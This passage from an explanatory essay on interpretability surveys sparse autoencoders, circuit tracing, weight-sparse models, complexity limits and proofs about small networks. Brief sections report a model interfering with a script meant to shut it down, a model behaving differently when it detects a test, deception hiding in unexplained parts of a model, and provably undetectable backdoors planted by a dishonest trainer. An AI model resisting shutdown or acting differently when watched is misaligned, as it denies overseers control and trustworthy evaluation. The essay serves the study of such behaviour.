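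A larger dictionary reduces the error, but it takes more compute to train and eventually stops being an explanation. At the extreme, it would have one entry for every piece of text, like the committee program that looks up its answer in a stored list.

The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn features that mislead people. In the two-unit example, a separate entry for "A and B together" could rebuild the values 0.5 and 0.87 with a penalty of only $\lambda$, half the penalty for using A and B separately. If A and B often occur together, training may therefore create the combined entry. Barez and colleagues describe a related fault called absorption. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Anyone who used the label as an explicit rule would get that word wrong, and nothing in the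 label indicates the exception.

The features also depend on chance. According to Barez and colleagues, two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, but rare ones vary a lot.

Nobody has a list of a language model's real features, so it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by creating artificial data from features they had chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they report that three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though the reconstructions captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are right. Features may be easier or harder to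 recover from real language models than from this artificial data.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team put less work into autoencoders in 2025 because it doubted their usefulness. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the detector's training data. The autoencoders' features did worse than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's activity fitted to labelled examples, much like the formulas that statisticians fit to a judge's decisions. The probe also needs far less computation. Since the probe worked, the relevant information was present in the model's activity, and the autoencoder had presumably lost some of it or spread it over many features.

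This experiment was only one of the reasons. Other attempts to use autoencoders for practical tasks had also failed, including one to remove knowledge from a model. The few successes seemed rather contrived or were limited to finding out what a model contained.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*. They found that simpler methods did jobs such as finding mistakes in datasets about as well as sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders had looked promising at first because one feature tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than a dataset's official labels did.

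A probe can only detect something that a person has already thought of and labelled, so autoencoders may still be better for finding things nobody expected. The DeepMind team described its decision as provisional, and Google later released a new collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models.

### Tracing the steps behind one answer

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, tries to show this for one prompt at a time. It uses a relative of the autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds activity at one place, but a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it imitates a calculation. In the cross-layer version, each feature can contribute to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later one. The method works like this:

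1. Researchers build a replacement model in which transcoder features do the work of the MLPs.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns into the replacement, along with the scaling factors from layer normalisation. These then stay fixed.
3. At each layer they add a correction for whatever the features got wrong, so that the replacement matches the original exactly on this prompt.
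4. With so much held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a matter of multiplication and addition. Software calculates these effects and draws them as a graph.
5. Researchers remove weak links, group similar features and test the result by changing features in the original model.

In one test, Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step and had not just memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

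Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs covered only part of what the model was doing, and the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to understand.

The exact match in step 3 makes the features seem to explain more than they do, because the corrections make up for whatever the features miss. Barez and colleagues report that when transcoder features fully replaced the MLPs in a fairly small, 18-layer model, without corrections, the model's top choice for the next word agreed with the original's on only about half of the prompts. Early evidence suggests that larger sets of transcoders reconstruct the activity better, but researchers have done little systematic study of the effect of size.

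Step 2 also leaves out why the model attends to particular parts of the text. The attention patterns are fixed, so the graph shows only what the model did with the information it retrieved. The copying program that Huang and colleagues recovered depends almost entirely on attending to the right place, so a graph of this kind would leave out the main part of how it works.

Most methods of finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. A model's answer may contain thousands of tokens, and Barez and colleagues say that computations spanning many tokens remain hard to summarise.

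Some of these limits come partly from the amount of computing required. Training a set of transcoders for a Gemma model with 9 billion weights took about 3,844 hours on an advanced AI chip. Each transcoder feature writes separately to every later layer, so the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. A larger computing budget would help, but it wouldn't by itself make a graph of thousands of features easy to read.

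### Picking the right name in a sentence

Before researchers had these tools, they looked for circuits made of whole attention heads. The best-known example, which Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2022, concerns how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model correctly continues with "Mary".

The circuit follows a simple rule, giving the name that has appeared only once. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer attention away from John, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output. But the circuit needs over two dozen heads. Each head has 64 channels, the separate numbers it works with, so the explanation involves more than 1,500 channels, and it doesn't cover the MLPs.

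A few heads make the correct name less likely, and others are backups that copy the name only when researchers switch off the heads that normally do so. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* calls this self-repair, and adds that models can contain many separate groups of parts that do exactly the same thing. This makes an explanation harder to test, because if a researcher switches off an important head and a backup takes over, the answer hardly changes and the head looks unimportant.

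Barez and colleagues say that a circuit found in this way typically explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for.

### Language models with most weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid the tangle by training new language models. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, fewer than one weight in a hundred remained, so each unit had only a few connections. To explain a behaviour, they removed every part of the model that the behaviour didn't need.

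OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives an example from a model trained on computer code. In the programming language Python, a piece of text that starts with a single quotation mark must end with one, and the same goes for double marks. The model handles this in a few steps:

1. It records single and double marks in separate channels.
2. One unit in an MLP detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another tells the two kinds apart.
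3. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position.
4. The model predicts a closing mark of the same kind.

A programmer could have written this rule, but researchers can point to the few weights that carry it out. Leo Gao, who led the work at OpenAI, says such circuits, with only half a dozen channels and units, explain behaviours about as complex as picking the right name.

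Gao's group also used a somewhat stricter test. Researchers check a circuit by replacing the activity outside it with an average. In the earlier work, that average came from similar sentences about two people, so it could still carry general information about the task, such as that the next word should be a name. Gao's group averaged over all the training text, so the average carried less of this information.

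However, the comparison is between different models as well as different methods. GPT-2 small is an ordinary network, while the sparse models are new networks built to be readable. Finding a small circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that GPT-2 small contains a small circuit for the same task. Gao accepts that this makes the comparison harder, but guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models.

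Making a model sparser usually makes it less capable. A larger sparse model can recover some of that ability, but Barez and colleagues say it is hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Frontier models have far more. In a summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI team says weight-sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that nobody is likely to train a frontier model this way.

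A participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated the main results but argues, in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, that the small circuits may not reflect the model's true computations. The pruning software searches for any small set of parts that can do the task, so it could find a set that works by itself but plays a different role in the full model.

Gao also concedes that units and connections chosen at random from a sparse model are usually much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) addresses this problem by using a language model to help explain individual weights over the whole range of training text, instead of choosing a task first. It concludes that the weights are interpretable. If this holds up, it would be a step from explaining selected behaviours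 towards explaining a whole model, but only for weight-sparse networks.

### Full understanding or useful partial knowledge

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a full explanation. In the essay mentioned earlier, Gao argues that they should. He compares present methods to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a sketchy and often misleading picture. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs. He also thinks that knowing why a safety method works will help people judge whether it will keep working in future models.

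Gao proposes a demanding test of progress. Researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict the feature's activity from that explanation alone, and replace the real activity in the network with the predictions. If the explanations were complete rules, the network would perform as well as before. Current techniques score zero on the strictest measures, which he sees as a reason to work up from easier ones. His next target is a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018.

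The commenter who objected that nobody could hold all the detail in mind reasoned that reality is very detailed and that AI systems inherit much of that detail. The commenter also considered a weaker goal, in which people give well-supported answers to particular questions without proving that nothing else in the model matters. The commenter was once more hopeful about this goal, but thinks that self-repair and attention heads that push against the right answer make it difficult in practice, and asks why it should be called ambitious if researchers settle for it.

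A team could divide the detail among its members, as with any long program. Self-repair also makes experiments harder to interpret, but a researcher who knows about the backup heads can include them in the explanation, as Wang and colleagues did.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the addition network with the clock faces and now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has moved towards partial and practical aims. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he described this as a change from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Wiblin summarises Nanda as thinking that the most ambitious vision for interpretability is probably dead, because the technical and practical barriers are too great to overcome before companies deploy very powerful systems. That is mainly a forecast about time, and a full explanation could still be possible later, though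 Nanda allows that models may be too complex for people ever to understand fully.

Nanda's team prefers to try the simplest method first. The researchers once investigated a model that interfered with a script meant to shut it down. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was trying to finish the maths problems it had been given. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the interference stopped. They had explained one worrying behaviour well enough to change it without looking inside the network, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what happens inside it.

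Partial knowledge of a model's internals can also be useful. Barez and colleagues describe how Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers identified a direction in its activity linked to this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model would otherwise behave. They could do this without knowing how the model recognised a test.

The main worry about this approach, which Wiblin raised in the interview, is that even if researchers understood 90 per cent of a model, deception could be in the other 10 per cent, or in the last 1 per cent. Nanda agrees that interpretability can't rule this out, and wants to combine it with other safeguards. Amodei is more hopeful that researchers can get a full view of a model. He wants the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI scan for AI models, and has written that recent breakthroughs convinced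 him the field was on the right track.

The evidence surveyed by Barez and colleagues mostly supports modest expectations for now. Attempts at full understanding have succeeded mainly in small, controlled settings. Barez and colleagues also cite a recent experiment in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its situation changed. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that had only transcripts of what it had written.

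Barez and colleagues nevertheless call the current problems open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. But they think any translation from a network's raw numbers into concepts people understand loses some information. Nobody knows how much, because measuring the loss would require understanding the original computation.

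## What do mathematics and cryptography rule out?

Barez and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to understanding large models, but several mathematical results seem to present one. For example, most possible tables of answers have no short description, and some questions about programs have no general method of solution. These proofs are undisputed, but they are about all possible tables or all possible programs, so they limit interpretability only if trained networks meet their assumptions.

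### Counting tables and descriptions

The coin-toss table in the committee example has no short description because there are far more tables than short texts. With $n$ yes/no inputs, a table has $2^n$ rows. Each row can hold a yes or a no, so there are $2^{2^n}$ different tables. A description is a string of bits, and there are fewer than $2^k$ strings shorter than $k$ bits. Each string describes at most one table, so the share of tables with a description shorter than $k$ bits is less than

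$$\frac{2^k}{2^{2^n}}$$

Of the possible tables with twenty inputs and 1,048,576 rows, fewer than one in $2^{48{,}576}$, a number with more than 14,000 digits, can be described in under a million bits. A better description language doesn't help, because it can shorten the descriptions of some tables only by using up short strings that could have described others.

The proof needs no unproven assumptions, but it applies to tables picked at random, and training does not pick tables at random. A network can't represent most tables. The largest of ARC's test networks has 1,408 weights, which take up 45,056 bits at 32 bits per weight, so whatever the network computes has a description of about that length.

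A network that generalises is also unlikely to contain a random table. Nanda's addition network got almost all its unseen sums right. If those answers had been random numbers from 0 to 112, no method could have got more than about one in 113 right on average. A network can do better than chance on unseen cases only if the seen cases carry information about them, and in a random table they don't. This fits the finding that networks which generalise to longer inputs are the ones researchers can usually turn into short programs.

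Generalising well doesn't guarantee a short description, though. Suppose a table with twenty inputs follows the majority rule except in 5 per cent of its rows, chosen at random. A network that learned the rule from half the table would be right about 95 per cent of the time on the other half, which most people would call good generalisation. But a complete description must also list the exceptions, and for almost any random choice that takes about 300,000 bits, roughly the length of a 6,000-word essay. A network trained on every row could learn all the exceptions.

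### Facts that no rule shortens

Much of what networks learn may consist of such exceptions. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. These hold what it learned from pictures of many kinds of object, and the visual world has a lot of detail that doesn't follow from anything simpler. Some neuroscientists suspect that brains are similar, and that the rules by which brains develop and learn will be much easier to understand than the results.

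Detail of this kind is hard to compress. If a company gives 1,000 customers random seven-digit telephone numbers, each number takes about 23 bits to record, and the whole list takes about 23,000. No rule can record such lists in fewer bits on average. Real facts are usually more regular. For example, customers in one town may share the first three digits of their numbers, and a rule can use that to shorten the list. But a language model that can answer questions about thousands of towns, people and chemicals has presumably stored many facts that nobody could work out from the others.

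Irregular facts make a description longer but no less explicit. A telephone directory is a clear set of rules (for this name, dial this number), and anyone can check an entry. The counting argument therefore rules out a short, complete account of a model that has memorised a great deal, but not a long complete account or a short account of the parts that follow a pattern.

One fairly short way to specify a trained network exactly is to give the training program, the data and the random numbers used in training. Anyone with enough computing power could rerun the program and get the same weights, if the hardware did arithmetic in exactly the same way. For the object recogniser, the program is under 100 lines, though the pictures take up far more space. But this specification does not help a reader predict what the network will do.

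Some researchers do want to explain networks through training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out that researchers can record every weight at every step of training, and concludes that the process is hard to understand because it is complex, not because any of it is hidden. It proposes a theory modelled on physics, which would predict overall quantities such as how a network's error falls as the network grows. The theory would deliberately leave out most of the detail, as a theory of gases leaves out the position of each molecule. It could succeed completely without identifying which facts a particular model has stored.

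### Using length to compare explanations

The example of the 5 per cent exceptions suggests scoring an explanation by adding the length of the rule to the length of the corrections it needs. "An even number of yes votes" gets one row of the eight-row table wrong, and the correction takes 3 bits to identify that row. A longer rule might need no correction, and the better rule is the one with the smaller total. Statisticians use this principle, called minimum description length, to choose between theories of noisy data.

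Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply it to neural networks. They treat the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the theory:

$$\text{length of the behaviour} = \text{length of the explanation} + \text{length of the corrections}$$

The first term on the right measures complexity, and the second measures how unfaithful the explanation is. Because researchers can inspect the whole network, they don't have to guess how much of the data is noise. Gauderis and colleagues therefore prefer to set an acceptable level of error and look for the shortest explanation within that limit. They also require the explanation to be detailed enough to rebuild each part of the network it covers, not just the final output.

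Measuring the length of an explanation is harder, because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues divide it into the length of the notation for the parts and their connections, which a computer can calculate, and the length of the commentary needed to relate each part to ideas the reader already has. Rewriting a network in simpler parts improves the explanation only if it shortens the notation by at least as much as it lengthens the commentary. A rewrite that removes 4,000 bits of notation but adds 5,000 bits of commentary makes the explanation 1,000 bits longer. Quinlan's chess tree, which a computer could run quickly but a chess master could not follow, needed a long commentary.

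In practice, most methods are designed to reduce the first quantity, in the hope that the second will fall too. Gauderis and colleagues trace this hope to a conjecture they call explanatory optimism: people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned to explain its subject. On this view, the regularities that help a network with a task are probably the ones people use too. They don't claim to have proved the conjecture, and their formal results don't depend on it.

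They also cite a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into simple pieces, each of which depends on only a few variables, and that the number of pieces grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. A network's function can therefore be decomposed into small parts, but there may still be millions of them, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they correspond to ideas a person would recognise.

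Another weakness of description length as a measure of understanding, which Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge, is that it normally assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. A table that a cipher generates from a short key counts as very simple by this measure, even though a person with the key would need a computer to use it. A further problem is that no program can find the shortest description of every text, which is a classic result.

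### What no program can decide about other programs

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what a program computes, such as whether it adds two numbers correctly, except questions whose answer is the same for all programs.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program adds two numbers correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then adds two numbers. The new program adds correctly if P stops, but never reaches the addition if P runs for ever. The checker's answer would reveal whether P stops, and Turing proved that no program can always determine that.

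Rice's theorem is about programs that can run for an unlimited time with unlimited memory. An ordinary trained network uses limited memory and performs a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. It also accepts only a finite number of different inputs, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In principle, someone could settle any question about its behaviour by running it on every possible input.

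Language models can calculate for much longer by writing text and reading it back. They can still read only a limited amount of text at once, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the model by itself. It would apply to an idealised model with unlimited external storage, but even then it would rule out only a single method that works for every program. People often prove things about particular programs, as Michaud's group did when they showed that their extracted adder works for binary numbers of any length.

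### How hard it is to find a circuit

One could in principle try every input to a finite network, but even small black-and-white images come in about $10^{236}$ varieties. The practical limit is therefore how much computation a question requires. The same limit applies to searching through a network's parts. A computer can test all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 units, but a group of 100 units has about $10^{30}$ subsets, too many to test.

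*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether there are better ways to search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons than trying everything. Many of the problems it studies are NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem quickly, but on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method always finds a solution quickly. "Quickly" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

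| What the researcher wants to find | For one known input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit below a given size that gives the network's answer by itself | NP-complete | Harder still |
| A set of units below a given size whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| A circuit of any size, with one unit known to be essential to it | Quick | Not known |

The problem in the first row gets harder in the last column because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult there. A researcher can check a circuit on one input by running it once and comparing its answer with the network's, but checking it on every input requires showing that the two never disagree. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why researchers often find circuits that match a network on the test examples but fail on others.

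Obvious ways around the difficulty don't work in general. The problems in the first two rows remain hard in networks with few layers. Accepting a circuit that is only nearly the smallest doesn't help much, because no quick method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or as close to it in percentage terms as the researcher likes. *Hard to Explain* (2024) finds that questions about why a multilayer perceptron made a decision are just as hard, in this sense, when restricted to inputs that resemble the model's data. This is because such a network can imitate any logic circuit, so questions about the network are at least as hard as the corresponding questions about logic circuits.

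The problem in the third row is quick to solve because it requires much less. The whole network gives the right answer and an empty one doesn't, so if a researcher removes units one after another, the answer must change at some point. He can find such a point by removing half the units, checking whether the answer is still right, then trying a quarter or three quarters, and so on. For 1,000 units this takes about ten tests. The remaining circuit may contain many useless units, but he knows one that it can't do without. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which remove one part at a time if little changes, find circuits of roughly this kind, not the smallest ones.

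These worst-case results show that any quick method must fail on some networks, but those could be networks that nobody would ever train. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that aren't faithful. Huang and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because their search succeeded on most of the transformers that generalised, even though it wasn't guaranteed to find the smallest program.

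NP-complete problems are also often solvable in practice. Engineers have spent decades improving SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, and these can often handle very large formulas from industry. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the one-input problems into such formulas. Researchers can't efficiently do the same for the problem of finding a small circuit that works on every input.

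### Behaviour that no efficient test can detect

Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case, not only the worst. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can contain behaviour that no efficient test will detect.

The proof is about a dishonest trainer who deliberately hides the behaviour. If testers can only run the network, the result covers any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. If testers can also read the weights, as interpretability researchers can, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the result only for two fairly simple training methods that rely on randomly chosen features. That version assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems. These include problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points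 in many dimensions, and the problem of finding a hidden cluster in a random network of connections.

In late 2026, Anthropic released a new quantum algorithm for attacking some lattice problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, writes that two important problems on structured lattices, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though the algorithm is too slow to be practical. But the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure of those lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices and says that other findings in the same release strengthen the theory behind them. Goldwasser and colleagues make an assumption about lattices in general, so it seems to survive. Their other assumptions don't depend on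 structured lattices either.

Most trained networks don't meet the conditions of the proof, because nobody has tampered with them. For the proof to apply to an untampered network, training would have to produce by accident something as well hidden as a cipher. That seems unlikely, since ciphers are designed so that examples reveal nothing and training uses only examples, but no theorem rules it out. When a network has been tampered with, the proof limits what other people can find out by testing it, but a complete description of the network still exists, because the trainer has one.

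### A program that is easier to identify than to predict

A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows that someone can understand a lot about a network without being able to say which inputs will change its output. The firm published a network with all its weights and one sample input, "vegetable dog", for which the output was 0, as it was for almost every other input. Solvers had to work out what the network did, and the natural goal was to find an input that gave a different output.

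A university student named Alex saw at once that nobody had trained the network, because all its weights were whole numbers. He started from the end. The last two layers compared 16 numbers with 16 stored ones, using units that output zero whenever their total is negative. Writing $[z]$ for such a unit's output, the test for a number $v$ against a stored value $x$ is

$$[v-x-1] - 2[v-x] + [v-x+1]$$

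If the stored value is 5 and $v$ is also 5, this gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If $v$ is 6, it gives 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and if $v$ is 4, all three terms are 0. The final unit adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only if every number matches.

The rest of the network was much harder. Alex cut about 2 million units to 75,000 by merging those that only passed a value along, then ran a solver on the result, but it never finished. He then worked out the range of values each unit could take and tried a SAT solver. After a day it had reduced the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000, but got no further.

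He made progress by reasoning that a puzzle designer would want a function that is hard to run backwards. The widths of the layers also repeated in 32 identical blocks, which suggested a hash function. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length number and is meant to be irreversible. He ran several common hash functions on test inputs, compared the results with the network's second-to-last layer, and found that md5 matched. He later matched the network's units to md5's variables and found a mistake its designers hadn't known about in how the network handled inputs longer than 32 characters.

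By then Alex had a short, readable and almost entirely accurate account of the network: it computes the md5 hash of the input and outputs 1 if the hash equals a stored number. Anyone can use this rule to predict the output for any given input, but it doesn't reveal which input produces a 1. An md5 hash has $2^{128}$ possible values, so finding a match by trying a billion random texts a second would take about $10^{22}$ years on average.

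Alex found the answer only because the designers had made it easy to guess by leaving hints that it was two lowercase English words separated by a space. He had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, but a longer list contained both words.

Knowing a program is enough to predict what it does in a given case, but sometimes not enough to work out which cases produce a given behaviour. For most rules, we can do both. The rule "at least two of three", for example, makes it obvious which votes will pass. Cryptographers designed functions like md5 to be easy to compute but hard to reverse, and a network that learned from ordinary data has no obvious reason to contain one. Still, people who worry about rare behaviour usually want to know when it will happen, and a faithful, readable set of rules does not guarantee that they can find out.

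### Several explanations of one network

Alex could be fairly sure that md5 was the right description, since people had built the network to compute it. A trained network, however, may have no single right description. Quine raised the same problem about grammar, and it can arise even in a small network.

Suppose that a network outputs "yes" when an odd number of three committee members vote yes. It could check whether the first two votes differ and then compare the result with the third, or check whether the last two differ and then compare the result with the first. Both methods always give the right answer. If the trained network contains both, a researcher looking for a small part of it that computes the answer could find either one. After careful tests, one researcher could report that the network combines the first two votes before using the third, while another could report with equal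 confidence that it starts with the last two.

Something like this happens in real networks. A 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, cited in Yavuz's *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), examined networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Usually several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Yavuz looked for a similar effect in three small language models, using two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The main character is Simba, and the answer is Scar.

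For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units and replaced their values with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The models then usually ranked the intermediate answer, such as Simba, above the final one. Replacing 12 random units never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and counted the questions for which two subsets with no unit in common could each switch the answer.

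| Model | Questions where all 12 units switched the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets could each do it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model's initial confidence in its answer was lower, presumably because a smaller change was then enough to alter it. This is a small pilot study by one researcher, and it can't reveal alternatives outside the 12 chosen units. It also doesn't show that there are two incompatible explanations. Cutting off the fuel or disconnecting the battery will stop a car, but a single account of the engine covers both. The results do undermine the common practice of finding one group of units that changes an answer and presenting it as the mechanism.

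In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 units in a fourth model whose removal made it less sure of the capitals of countries. Removing random units had almost no effect, and the same 12 also mattered for new questions. The model needed a steady signal from these units, but there was no sign that the signal had anything to do with any particular capital. The units' values barely changed from one question to the next, and swapping in the values from a question about a different country made no difference. The removal results alone would have looked like good evidence that the units store something about capitals.

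Some disagreements between explanations are harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit always has at least one interpretation, the circuit itself, and that choosing a different level of detail produces others. A physicist and a watchmaker can describe the same watch in different terms without contradicting each other. Redundant methods, as in the committee network, are not a deep problem either, because a fuller description can mention both.

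Non-uniqueness is more serious when researchers have too much freedom to decide what a network's activity stands for. Gauderis and colleagues report a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that researchers can match any explanation to any network unless they restrict how they assume the network represents things. For instance, someone with an elaborate enough codebook could label each state of a network that adds numbers as a step in a bread recipe. The network would then appear to follow the recipe, but only because of the codebook. Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only simple translations, such as reading a variable from a weighted sum of the activity. Experiments can then refute an explanation, but researchers could miss a variable that the network stores in a more complicated way.

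## Could anyone check a complete set of rules?

Researchers usually test one explanation of one behaviour at a time. A complete set of rules for a large language model would be far longer, and its length alone could make it impossible to check. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers built a sparse autoencoder for the model Claude 3 Sonnet with about 34 million entries, each meant to stand for one feature. Reading a label for each entry, at ten seconds per label, would take about 94,000 hours, or 47 years of full-time work.

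Forty-seven people could finish the reading in a year, which would be expensive but possible. They would still know little about how the features affect one another. There are about 580 trillion pairs of features, and at ten seconds a pair, one reader would need 180 million years without a break. Most pairs presumably never interact, but a checker needs a way to tell which ones do. Digital's engineers had this problem with XCON, which had only a few thousand rules, because changing one rule could stop another from running. Gauderis and colleagues add that if researchers divide a model into the wrong parts, they can describe every part correctly and still not explain what the whole model does.

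"Checking" can also mean three things. Suppose a neural network decides how much paracetamol to give hospital patients, and researchers have written out its rules. They might check that the rules match the network. They might check that the rules have a stated property, such as never allowing an adult more than 4 grams in a calendar day. Or they might check that this property is the one they want. Here it isn't, because the rules could allow 4 grams at eleven in the evening and another 4 grams two hours later. A mathematical proof can settle whether the rules match the network and whether they keep to the limit, but not whether the hospital chose the right limit.

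### Proving that an explanation fits a network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a strict test of whether people understand a network: their understanding should shorten a proof about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A computer can find a network's exact accuracy by trying all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. This requires no understanding of the network, but the researchers estimate that it takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion.

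In each network, a single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates. Because the head takes an average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. To prove that a network handles the list 12, 7, 40, 31, it is therefore roughly enough to check 12, 12, 40, 31 and 7, 7, 40, 31. A proof that uses this shortcut only has to consider lists with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs assume the worst case for whole groups of small numbers instead of checking each one.

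| Method of proof | Operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Try only lists with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about groups of small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, but with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

All four rows are about the same networks, which are actually right 99.9 per cent of the time. The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the networks, and a proof has to allow for the most damage these could do. Suppose that the right answer scores 5 points more than its nearest rival, and that four unexplained parts of the network could each change the difference by up to 2 points. In practice these changes may mostly cancel out, but unless we can explain why, the proof has to allow for a total change of 8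 points. That is more than the 5-point lead, so the proof can't guarantee that the network will choose the right answer.

This problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps of a calculation. In one case, the error that Gross and colleagues had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why these errors stay small. If they are right, some of the short proofs researchers want don't exist, and people would have to settle for guarantees about typical cases rather than worst cases.

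A proof that fails can expose a gap in an explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two ways of shuffling five objects into a single shuffle with the same effect. Two earlier groups had given different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues found a more detailed explanation that partly reconciled the two, and used it to construct an idealised version of each network. The idealised version is symmetrical enough that one run checks it on every input. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised network's scores. Wherever the idealised network's lead for the right answer was larger than that distance, the real network had to be right too.

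The check took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair of shuffles. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but for about half it guaranteed nothing. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks did not work as the team had described. One of the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee for any network.

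Experiments had not revealed that weakness. In the work that proposed the earlier explanation, changing parts of a network had roughly the expected effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results again seemed to support it. But a failed proof is weak evidence that an explanation is false, because the proof may rely on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

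Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the same standard to networks that add with the pizza algorithm. Earlier researchers knew what the MLP in these networks did only because they had tried every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP does it. Each unit contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. With this explanation, they could put an upper limit on the MLP's error from its weights alone, without running it on every pair of numbers.

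### Larger models and changes of wording

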